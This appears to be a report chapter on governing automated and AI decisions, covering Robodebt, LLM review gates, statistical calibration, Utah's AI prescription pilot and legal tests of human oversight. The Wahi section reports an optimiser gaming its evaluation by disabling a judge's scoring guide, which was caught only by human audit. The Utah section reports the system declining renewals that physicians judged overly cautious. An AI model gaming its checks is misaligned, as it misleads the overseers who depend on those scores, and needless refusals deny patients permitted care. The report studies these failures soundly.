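Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a correct calculation can produce unlawful decisions on a large scale. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income in tax office records. If the figures didn't match and the person gave no explanation the agency accepted, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, recalculate the benefit and raise a debt.

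Benefits depended on income in each fortnight. A simplified benefit might pay A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, and correctly receives the full benefit.

| In each benefit fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income |
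|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$550 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic and the benefit formula are correct, but the formula requires her actual income for each fortnight, which was never A$1,000.

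Suppose that her neighbour earned A$1,000 every fortnight all year, claimed the benefit from January to June and reported no income. He does owe A$5,850. The tax office holds the same annual income figure for both, and the agency has paid both the same amount. No program could distinguish between them using only those records, so the agency needed payslips or bank records before it raised a debt.

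The agency instead left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato brought in the Federal Court, the government conceded that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people.

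The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the problem. The failure therefore began well before anyone ran the software, when officials adopted a formalisation that their own lawyers had reason to reject.

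The Commission found that tribunal members repeatedly set aside debts that rested on averaging, yet the agency neither challenged those rulings nor stopped using the method. The system went on sending the same kind of debt to people who hadn't appealed. When a successful appeal exposes an error in a rule, the organisation should suspend the rule and recheck the other cases decided under it.

The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would tell people in plain language when they use automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The Commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a general framework in late 2024.

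Australian law on automated decisions is spread over many statutes. The social security legislation, for example, lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the official's own. Unlike Germany's section 35a, it doesn't limit this power to decisions that involve no discretion. Such a limit might not have stopped Robodebt, because whether someone owes a debt is a question of fact and law rather than discretion.

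A broader duty starts on 10 December 2026, under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. Government agencies and companies that the Privacy Act covers must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of decisions involved. These disclosures will help people find out that a program was involved, but the duty gives them no new right to have a decision reviewed.

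### Fixed checks around language models

Language models cannot offer the guarantee that a sound verifier does, and many organisations want to restrain them with fixed rules. The evidence so far suggests giving these rules the power to refuse, and leaving the rest of the decision to the model or a person.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested this on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. A panel of three language models read the evidence on each claim and voted on whether it supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. A separate validator split each claim into parts, labelled the evidence on each part and applied a fixed rule to the labels.

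When the validator decided alone, accuracy on the 100 claims with one-sided evidence fell from 0.78 to 0.39. The rule could not weigh parts of a claim by their importance to the main question, so a minor complication could count as much as the central fact. When used as a veto, the validator could only change the panel's verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "conflicting".

| Method | Accuracy on one-sided claims | Conflicting claims wrongly given a direction | Errors among all "supported" and "refuted" verdicts |
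|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 0.78 | 18.7% | 31.0% |
| Panel with veto | 0.65 | 10.0% | 22.6% |
| Panel with confidence threshold | 0.65 | 10.7% | 20.7% |
| Panel with veto and a lower threshold | 0.64 | 8.7% | 20.0% |

The veto preserved much more accuracy because it could only withhold a verdict, not change "supported" to "refuted". It still withheld 13 correct verdicts out of 100, and ignoring verdicts in which the panel had low confidence worked about as well. Combining the two methods gave slightly better figures than ignoring low-confidence verdicts alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

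Xu's validator can also let a bad verdict through, so it is not a sound verifier. Its rule is fixed, but a language model supplies the labels the rule is applied to, and those labels can be wrong. An organisation that calls such a system "deterministic" should check whether the inputs are deterministic as well as the rule.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, studied how much power to give an AI reviewer. In each task, a model had seven options and was told to pick the best one that satisfied a fixed constraint. A second call to the same model reviewed the choice. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always became the final decision. Under the "evidence gate", it became final only if a program confirmed from the task data that the original choice broke the constraint and the replacement satisfied it. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in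 the results came only from how much authority the reviewer had.

The experiment used two small open-weight models and two kinds of task, choosing a policy and choosing a portfolio of public projects. The figures show how much more often, in percentage points, the evidence gate led to the best final decision than broad override did.

| Task and model | Original choice was best | Original choice broke the constraint | Original choice was allowed but not best |
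|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones for each model, and the gate replaced none. This was guaranteed, because correct choices break no constraint and so the program would never approve changing them. For the same reason, the gate blocked every improvement to a choice that was allowed but not best, which was a serious drawback on the portfolio tasks.

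Which rule is better therefore depends on how good the original choices are. Suppose none of them breaks the constraint and a share *x* are already best. For Qwen on the portfolio tasks, the gate wins if

59.4x > 51.0(1 − x)

which means that *x* must exceed about 46%. For Mistral the figure is 68%, whereas on the policy tasks it is below 7% for both models. An organisation would need to measure its own figures, and might still prefer the gate below the break-even point if breaking the constraint is much worse than missing the best option.

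Telling the reviewer that it may leave good work alone is not a reliable substitute for the gate. Ali repeated part of the policy experiment, this time letting the models explicitly choose to retain, replace or escalate. Qwen retained all 48 correct choices, but Mistral replaced all 48, and neither model ever escalated. Current frontier models would presumably spoil far fewer correct choices than these two. The gate's protection does not depend on how good the model is, but it does require a constraint that a program can check.

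Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on a similar division of authority in commercial use. One language model proposes changes to the instructions of an AI system, such as one that reviews contracts. Each change must first pass fixed checks, and then a second language model judges whether it makes sense. A change goes ahead only if it passes both, so the judge cannot approve a change that the fixed checks have rejected. The change stays only if the system's measured pass rate does not fall.

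In about fifty rounds, the fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes prevented, but there was no comparison run without the checks. Some of the rejected changes may have been harmless, since two had only exceeded a cap on the number of examples.

The fixed parts of such a system can also reward the wrong thing. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection rule promoted the broken version. Only a human audit caught the problem. In another case, a data error had marked some contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted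 the correct tax rules to match. If nobody can override a check, someone outside the process therefore needs to inspect its reference data, and the check should reject missing values instead of filling them in.

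## Granting authority on measured error rates

People can agree on a written criterion that takes too long to apply to every case. For example, a hospital might use a language model to draft the list of medicines in each discharge letter. The approved criterion is that every drug and dose matches the ward's paper chart and the records of the patient's own doctor. A pharmacist needs about 20 minutes to check one list, so the hospital can check several hundred lists but not the 20,000 it sends out each year.

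No program can be a sound verifier here, because it has no access to the paper charts. Tan puts such tasks in Type B, where a statistical gate replaces the verifier. Software scores each draft using signals it can compute, such as whether two separate drafts list the same drugs. Drafts that score above a threshold go out, and a pharmacist checks the rest. The hospital calibrates the gate by comparing scores with pharmacists' findings on a sample of drafts, and uses the results to set the threshold.

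### Calibrating the gate

1. Declare the population, such as adults leaving the general wards. The result will not hold for the children's ward.
2. Fix the version of the model, because a new version needs a new calibration.
3. Obtain trusted labels. Pharmacists check a random sample of drafts against the criterion, preferably without seeing the scores.
4. Set the targets: α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted drafts; c, the smallest acceptable share of drafts that the gate accepts; and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample misleads the hospital.
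5. Choose the threshold by a statistical method that meets all three targets.

Let η be the true share of accepted drafts that break the criterion, and P(E) the share of drafts that the gate accepts. The method has to satisfy

P(η ≤ α and P(E) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability accounts for chance variation in the sample. If δ is 0.05, at least 95% of samples would lead the hospital to a gate that meets both targets. Without the minimum share, a gate could avoid accepting errors by accepting nothing.

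The error rate that remains after the gate matters more than the model's overall accuracy. A model that gets 10% of its drafts wrong may be safe if the gate catches nearly all of the errors. If the gate catches none, even a model that gets 2% wrong fails a 1% target.

Labels from a second language model would be cheap but unreliable. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models which found that their errors were substantially correlated, so two models may agree on the same mistake. Agreement between models can contribute to the score, but the hospital still needs the pharmacists' labels to measure how well the score predicts a correct list.

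### How many cases it takes

In the simplest case, the hospital fixes the threshold beforehand, pharmacists check *k* accepted drafts, and they find no errors. If each accepted draft independently has probability η of breaking the criterion, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − η)ᵏ. To rule out an error rate above α, the hospital needs a sample so large that an error rate of α would rarely leave it clean:

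(1 − α)ᵏ ≤ δ

k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α) ≈ ln(1/δ) / α

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the hospital needs roughly 3/α accepted drafts.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Accepted drafts to check, with no errors found | Pharmacist time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |

If the gate accepts 70% of drafts, the hospital has to generate about 430 to get 299 accepted ones.

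Good gates often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, there is a 78% chance that 299 accepted drafts will include at least one error. The hospital can allow one error if it checks 473 accepted drafts instead. It has to choose the plan in advance, because a hospital that keeps drawing new samples until one has no errors will eventually approve a bad gate. The calculation also isn't valid if the hospital uses the same sample to choose the threshold, although other statistical methods allow for that.

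The result depends on how accurate the labels are. If pharmacists miss half of the errors, a clean sample of 299 supports a limit of about 2%, not 1%.

An acceptable average error rate can also hide a dangerously high rate in one group. If the error rate is 0.5% for most patients but 10% for the one in twenty with kidney disease, the overall rate is just under 1%. Mistakes about medicines can be especially harmful to patients with kidney disease, so the hospital should calibrate the gate for them on a separate sample of 299.

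One-off decisions cannot be calibrated. A team choosing the design concept for one footbridge has no series of equivalent choices to sample. It could group the bridge with all footbridges or with all river crossings, but the two groups may have different error rates and the team would have no sound basis for choosing between them. Tan does not allow a personal estimate of probability as a substitute, so without a sound verifier a person must decide. Decisions with no agreed right answer cannot be calibrated either, because nobody can label the sampled answers as right or wrong.

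### Flagged and silent errors

An error does much less harm when a reviewer sees it before it takes effect than when nobody sees it. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, calls unseen errors "silent errors" and argues that institutions should measure them separately from accuracy. In the hospital, a silent error is a wrong list that the gate accepts.

Seck's Cognitive Core system splits a decision into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging its own conclusion. A final step decides whether the result may take effect or must wait for a person. Seck tested the system and two standard ways of prompting a language model, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. Each appeal had one of four right answers: overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn part of it, or send it back because the insurer's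 notice was defective.

| System | Correct | Wrong but held for review | Wrong with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| ReAct | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 4 | 0 | 7 |

These counts come from the case-by-case results. Seck's own totals credit each system with one more correct answer.

In one case, a patient wanted surgery at two levels of the neck, but only one level met the insurer's criteria. All three systems wrongly overturned the whole refusal. Cognitive Core held the case for human review because its conclusion had twice failed the system's own challenge.

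This is weak evidence that Cognitive Core can identify its own errors. It held 7 of the 11 cases for review, and seven cases picked at random would have had a 38% chance of including both errors. Only four cases went ahead without mandatory review, and by the formula above, four cases without an error rule out only error rates above 53%. The comparison also favours Cognitive Core because the other two systems could not flag cases, so all their errors were necessarily silent. Seck chose the cases to expose the weaknesses that the design addresses, and acknowledges that 11 are too few for reliable accuracy figures.

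### Comparing the gate with the old process

A low error rate among accepted cases doesn't show that the gate is an improvement, because the old process may have had an even lower one. Tan's comparison for a sound verifier needed only the old error rate and the fidelity gap. A statistical gate also lets through some outputs that break the criterion, which adds two terms:

gain = P(E) × [q − η − γ + ω]

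The gain is the change in the share of all cases that end with an acceptable result.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| P(E) | Share of cases the gate accepts | Drafts that go out unchecked |
| q | Old process's error rate on those same cases | Lists that staff would have got wrong |
| η | Share of accepted outputs that break the criterion | A dose doesn't match the records |
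| γ | Share that meet the criterion but not the requirement | The list matches the records but omits ibuprofen that the patient buys without a prescription |
| ω | Share that break the criterion but meet the requirement | The dose is right and the record is out of date |

Accepted drafts that fail the requirement either break the criterion as well (η − ω) or meet it (γ). The formula subtracts their combined rate, η − ω + γ, from the old error rate, q. As before, this assumes that rejected cases turn out as well as they would have under the old process.

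Suppose the gate accepts 70% of drafts, η is 1%, γ is 2% and ω is zero. If staff would have got 4% of the accepted cases wrong, the gain is

0.7 × (0.04 − 0.01 − 0.02) = 0.007

or 0.7 more acceptable lists per 100 patients. If staff would have got only 2% wrong, the result is −0.007, and the hospital sends out 0.7 fewer acceptable lists per 100. The gate is the same in both cases and passes the same 1% calibration.

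Calibration limits only η, and here γ is twice as large. Halving η would take about twice as many checked drafts and gain 0.35 lists per 100 patients. Asking patients what they buy at the pharmacy and adding the answer to the criterion might help more than halving η.

Measuring the old error rate also takes a lot of work. Staff would have to write lists for the accepted cases without seeing the drafts, and someone would have to check those lists too. If the rate is near 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 cases, several times as many as the calibration. Many organisations will therefore find it easier to show that a gate makes few errors than to show that it makes fewer errors than their staff did.

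### Audits and ageing evidence

An organisation has to keep checking a calibrated gate, because the cases may change. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied how much staff time this takes in fraud detection. A model scores each payment. The company can automatically approve low-scoring payments and block the highest-scoring ones, while analysts decide the rest. It also audits a random share of all payments. Auditing a payment that an analyst would have reviewed anyway adds no work, but auditing an automated one takes staff time that automation was meant to free.

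Deng simulated these audits on public datasets. The largest test covered 334,125 online payments, with audit results arriving three days late.

| Share of payments audited | Share that people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With 5% audits, there was too little evidence to automate some groups of payments, so analysts had to review them. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best audit rate depended on the dataset and how late the results arrived. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions with 20% audits, the automated share fell from 75.3% when results were immediate to 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

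Audit results also lose value with age. Deng's method allows automatic approval of a group of payments only if

U + L × a ≤ α

where U is a statistical upper limit on the error rate in past audits, *a* is the average age of those audits, and L is the most that the error rate might have risen per period since then. In one example from the online payments, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds among low-scoring payments. U was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, and the audits were 15.2 days old on average. With L set at zero, the method allowed automatic approval. If L were just 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would be 2.06% and analysts would have to take back at least some of those payments.

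Across the whole test, raising L from zero to 0.01 points a day cut the automated share from 84.4% to 71.1%. At 0.05 points a day, the automated share was 5.4%.

The company cannot work out L from its current data because the outcomes of the newest payments are still unknown, so someone has to choose a value and defend it. In Deng's simulations, assuming no change when risk was rising led to unsafe authorisation in up to 99.96% of trials, compared with about 4% when the assumption was right. Setting L 50% higher than necessary was safe but nearly useless, because it cut the average chance of authorising a safe group from 29.5% to 1.2%.

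The method counts every fraud equally, whatever its value. In a set of European card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. People reviewed 46% of those card payments on average, but they had to review every payment in the busiest 5% of simulated hours, so a fraud team staffed for the average would fall behind.

### Google's limits on false alarms

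A checker's false alarm rate often limits its authority, because a wrongful block stops good work. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues described the limits Google set for tools that look for mistakes in engineers' code. A check that posted warnings during code review had to keep its false alarms below 10%, while one that stopped code from compiling had to have essentially none.

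Google counted a warning as an "effective false positive" if the engineer took no action on it, even if the warning was technically correct. Engineers could also click a button to report an unhelpful warning, so Google could collect the evidence during ordinary work, without separate audits. But this measure does not count the bugs a check misses, so a check that finds hardly any bugs can still pass.

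These limits were set when checkers followed fixed rules, but a company could apply them to language models too. In mathematics, the leading AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on scientific papers would have far exceeded the 10% limit.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions, with less physician review at each phase. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not technically allow this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

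The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

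| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy | Advise |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Gate |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Gate |

The system gains authority in phase two, when its approvals begin to take effect without a physician. A pharmacist can still refer any renewal to a physician. Phase three reduces the checking but does not give the system more authority.

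The quotas are large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If each patient makes one request and the system approves 72% of them, as it did in the early results, phase one gives 180 approved renewals. If reviewers found no errors among them, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.7%. If they also found none among the 720 approvals in phase two, that upper limit would fall to 0.4%. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. Reviewers would then check only about 72 approvals, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

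Phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a monthly sample of 5% would have a 61% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 10% would have a 37% chance.

The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said only that the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. Without a target error rate, officials will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

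Fierce Healthcare also reported results from the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and asked for more information on the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. After that second review, at least one physician had found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Physicians also agreed with 69% of the system's decisions not to renew, and called the other 31% overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

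The 97% figure is biased upward, because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had queried, so their answers could only raise the score. The 91% figure may be too low, because a request for more information does not prove that a renewal was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but if two physicians disagree on about 9% of renewals, their agreement with the AI cannot show that its error rate is below 1%.

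These results also don't show whether the AI is better than the process it would replace. If the remaining 3% of renewals were all errors, the AI would be an improvement only if doctors got more than 3% of the same renewals wrong, and the published results don't include the doctors' error rate. Comparing error rates also leaves out patients who would otherwise have gone without their medicine. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

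The drugs on the list vary widely in risk, from vitamins and antihistamines to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A single agreement rate for all of them could hide a problem with the most dangerous ones. The state could require a separate sample for those drugs or keep them under physician review for longer.

Doctors' organisations have objected to the plan. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. According to minutes published by the State of Utah, the board voted unanimously to ratify the letter, and the board and the state have since formed a working group. The American College of Physicians (ACP)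 argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently.

In August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that the system had been overly cautious and that the company could tune it to approve more renewals. Tuning would change the gate, so the earlier error rates would no longer apply. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots.

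Utah has also allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health for adults with acne that is not severe. The system chooses among preapproved topical treatments. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the system issues them, and then review a weekly sample. Even if the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the state could rule out only an error rate above about 3%. That may be enough for an acne cream, but it would be a poor basis for letting a system renew blood thinners.

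## Keeping advice from becoming the decision

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, the system's role is only to advise, but that holds in practice only if the physicians would stop a renewal they disagreed with. If they approved whatever appeared on the screen, the system would be making the decisions under the same written arrangement.

### How advice takes over

The simplest way for advice to become the decision is through a default. If "approve" is already selected and refusing means typing an explanation, a busy physician has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the patient. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who had to opt out.

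Ranking influences people by directing their attention. In *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), Epstein and Robertson showed undecided voters search results with pages favouring one candidate at the top, and found that this could shift their voting preferences by 20% or more. A recruiter who works down a ranked list of 500 applicants may never reach the bottom half.

Screening goes further, because the person never sees some of the cases, such as the 490 CVs that the recruitment tool in the earlier example left off its shortlist.

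A person with full authority over a decision can have too little time to use it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time for a doctor to assess a claim. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

A person with plenty of time may still be unable to check the advice. A loan officer who sees only a low credit score can't tell whether it reflects the applicant's missed payments or a stranger's debts recorded under the wrong name, so they can accept or ignore the score but can't correct it.

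### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this last problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

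Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was asked whether producing a credit score could count as such a decision when a bank had the final say. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that calculating a score does count as a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role.

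The court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

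SCHUFA's score came without a recommendation, which places it at this report's inform level, yet it largely determined the outcome. An organisation therefore can't establish how much authority a system really has by reading the description of its role.

The court's ruling does not specify how often a bank would have to depart from the scores for them to stop being decisions. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave.

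A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. Suppose software gives the right answer in 95% of cases. A perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, and a reviewer who never looks would agree 100% of the time. Over 20 cases, the perfect reviewer would have a 36% chance of agreeing with every one. The two reviewers differ in how they respond when the software is wrong, which agreement rates alone don't measure.

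### Legal tests of human involvement

Regulators have since tried to define what a person must do for a decision to count as that person's own. Three of their tests use different criteria.

| | UK draft guidance | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US FDA, Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Significant decisions about people | High-risk AI systems | Software that advises clinicians |
| Main question | Does a person really influence each decision? | Can the overseer understand, override and stop the system? | Can the clinician review the basis of the recommendation? |
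| If the answer is no | The decision is solely automated, and extra safeguards apply | The system does not meet the Act's requirements | The software is a medical device, which the FDA regulates |

The UK test is the most demanding about what people actually do. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The UK data protection regulator explains the phrase in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

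- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect, and designing the system or typing in its data doesn't count as review. By this standard, the first phase of Utah's pilot could involve meaningful human review, but the later phases could not, because physicians would see renewals only after the system had issued them.

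In the ICO's example of a decision that isn't solely automated, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The regulator also advises organisations to record how the person was involved. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO was already warning in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

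The current guidance is a draft. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (August 2026) described it as the clearest signal of the regulator's thinking while a statutory code was pending. Courts will have to take that code into account. Practice seems to lag behind, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

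The European Commission's *Article 14*, from the EU's AI Act, requires a system to enable its overseer to, among other things, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A system could meet all these requirements and still have an overseer who never uses the stop button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. This is unsurprising, because an inspector can check whether staff attended a training course but not whether they remained aware of the bias.

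The postponement that the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the human oversight duty itself is unchanged, but it will apply to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains when software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, the last of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on it. The full text, in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends telling clinicians in plain language what data the software needs, how its developers built and validated it, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's record.

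Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however well it explains its output, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. For instance, the FDA does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said how urgent a decision must be to count as "time critical".

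The FDA's test is useful well beyond medicine because an organisation can apply it before installing a system. But the test establishes only that a clinician could check the advice, so a system can pass even if nobody checks it.

Failing such tests can be expensive. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch regulator had fined Uber for fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the regulator found that it permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed and, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, says it never automated permanent deactivations. Such a dispute is much easier to settle if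 the company recorded who reviewed each case and what they looked at.

Recruiters may be next. European regulators have chosen automated recruitment decisions for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experimenters know which advice is wrong, so they can measure how often people follow it, which an agreement rate alone doesn't show. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

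| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers with different levels of experience performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the experts gave the wrong answer more than half the time in those cases. A hospital that tested its reviewers only with correct suggestions would wrongly conclude that beginners could do the job as well as specialists.

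Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

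The experiment had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. A real system would also be wrong in far fewer than half of cases, and its errors might be harder to notice.

Wrong advice can do harm even when it changes nobody's mind. If a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and the AI agrees, the doctor has less reason to order another test. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who estimated that such "false confirmation" affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. Showing the system's reasoning did not meaningfully reduce false confirmation.

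The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Average difference |
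|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| – where people were better alone | +0.46 |
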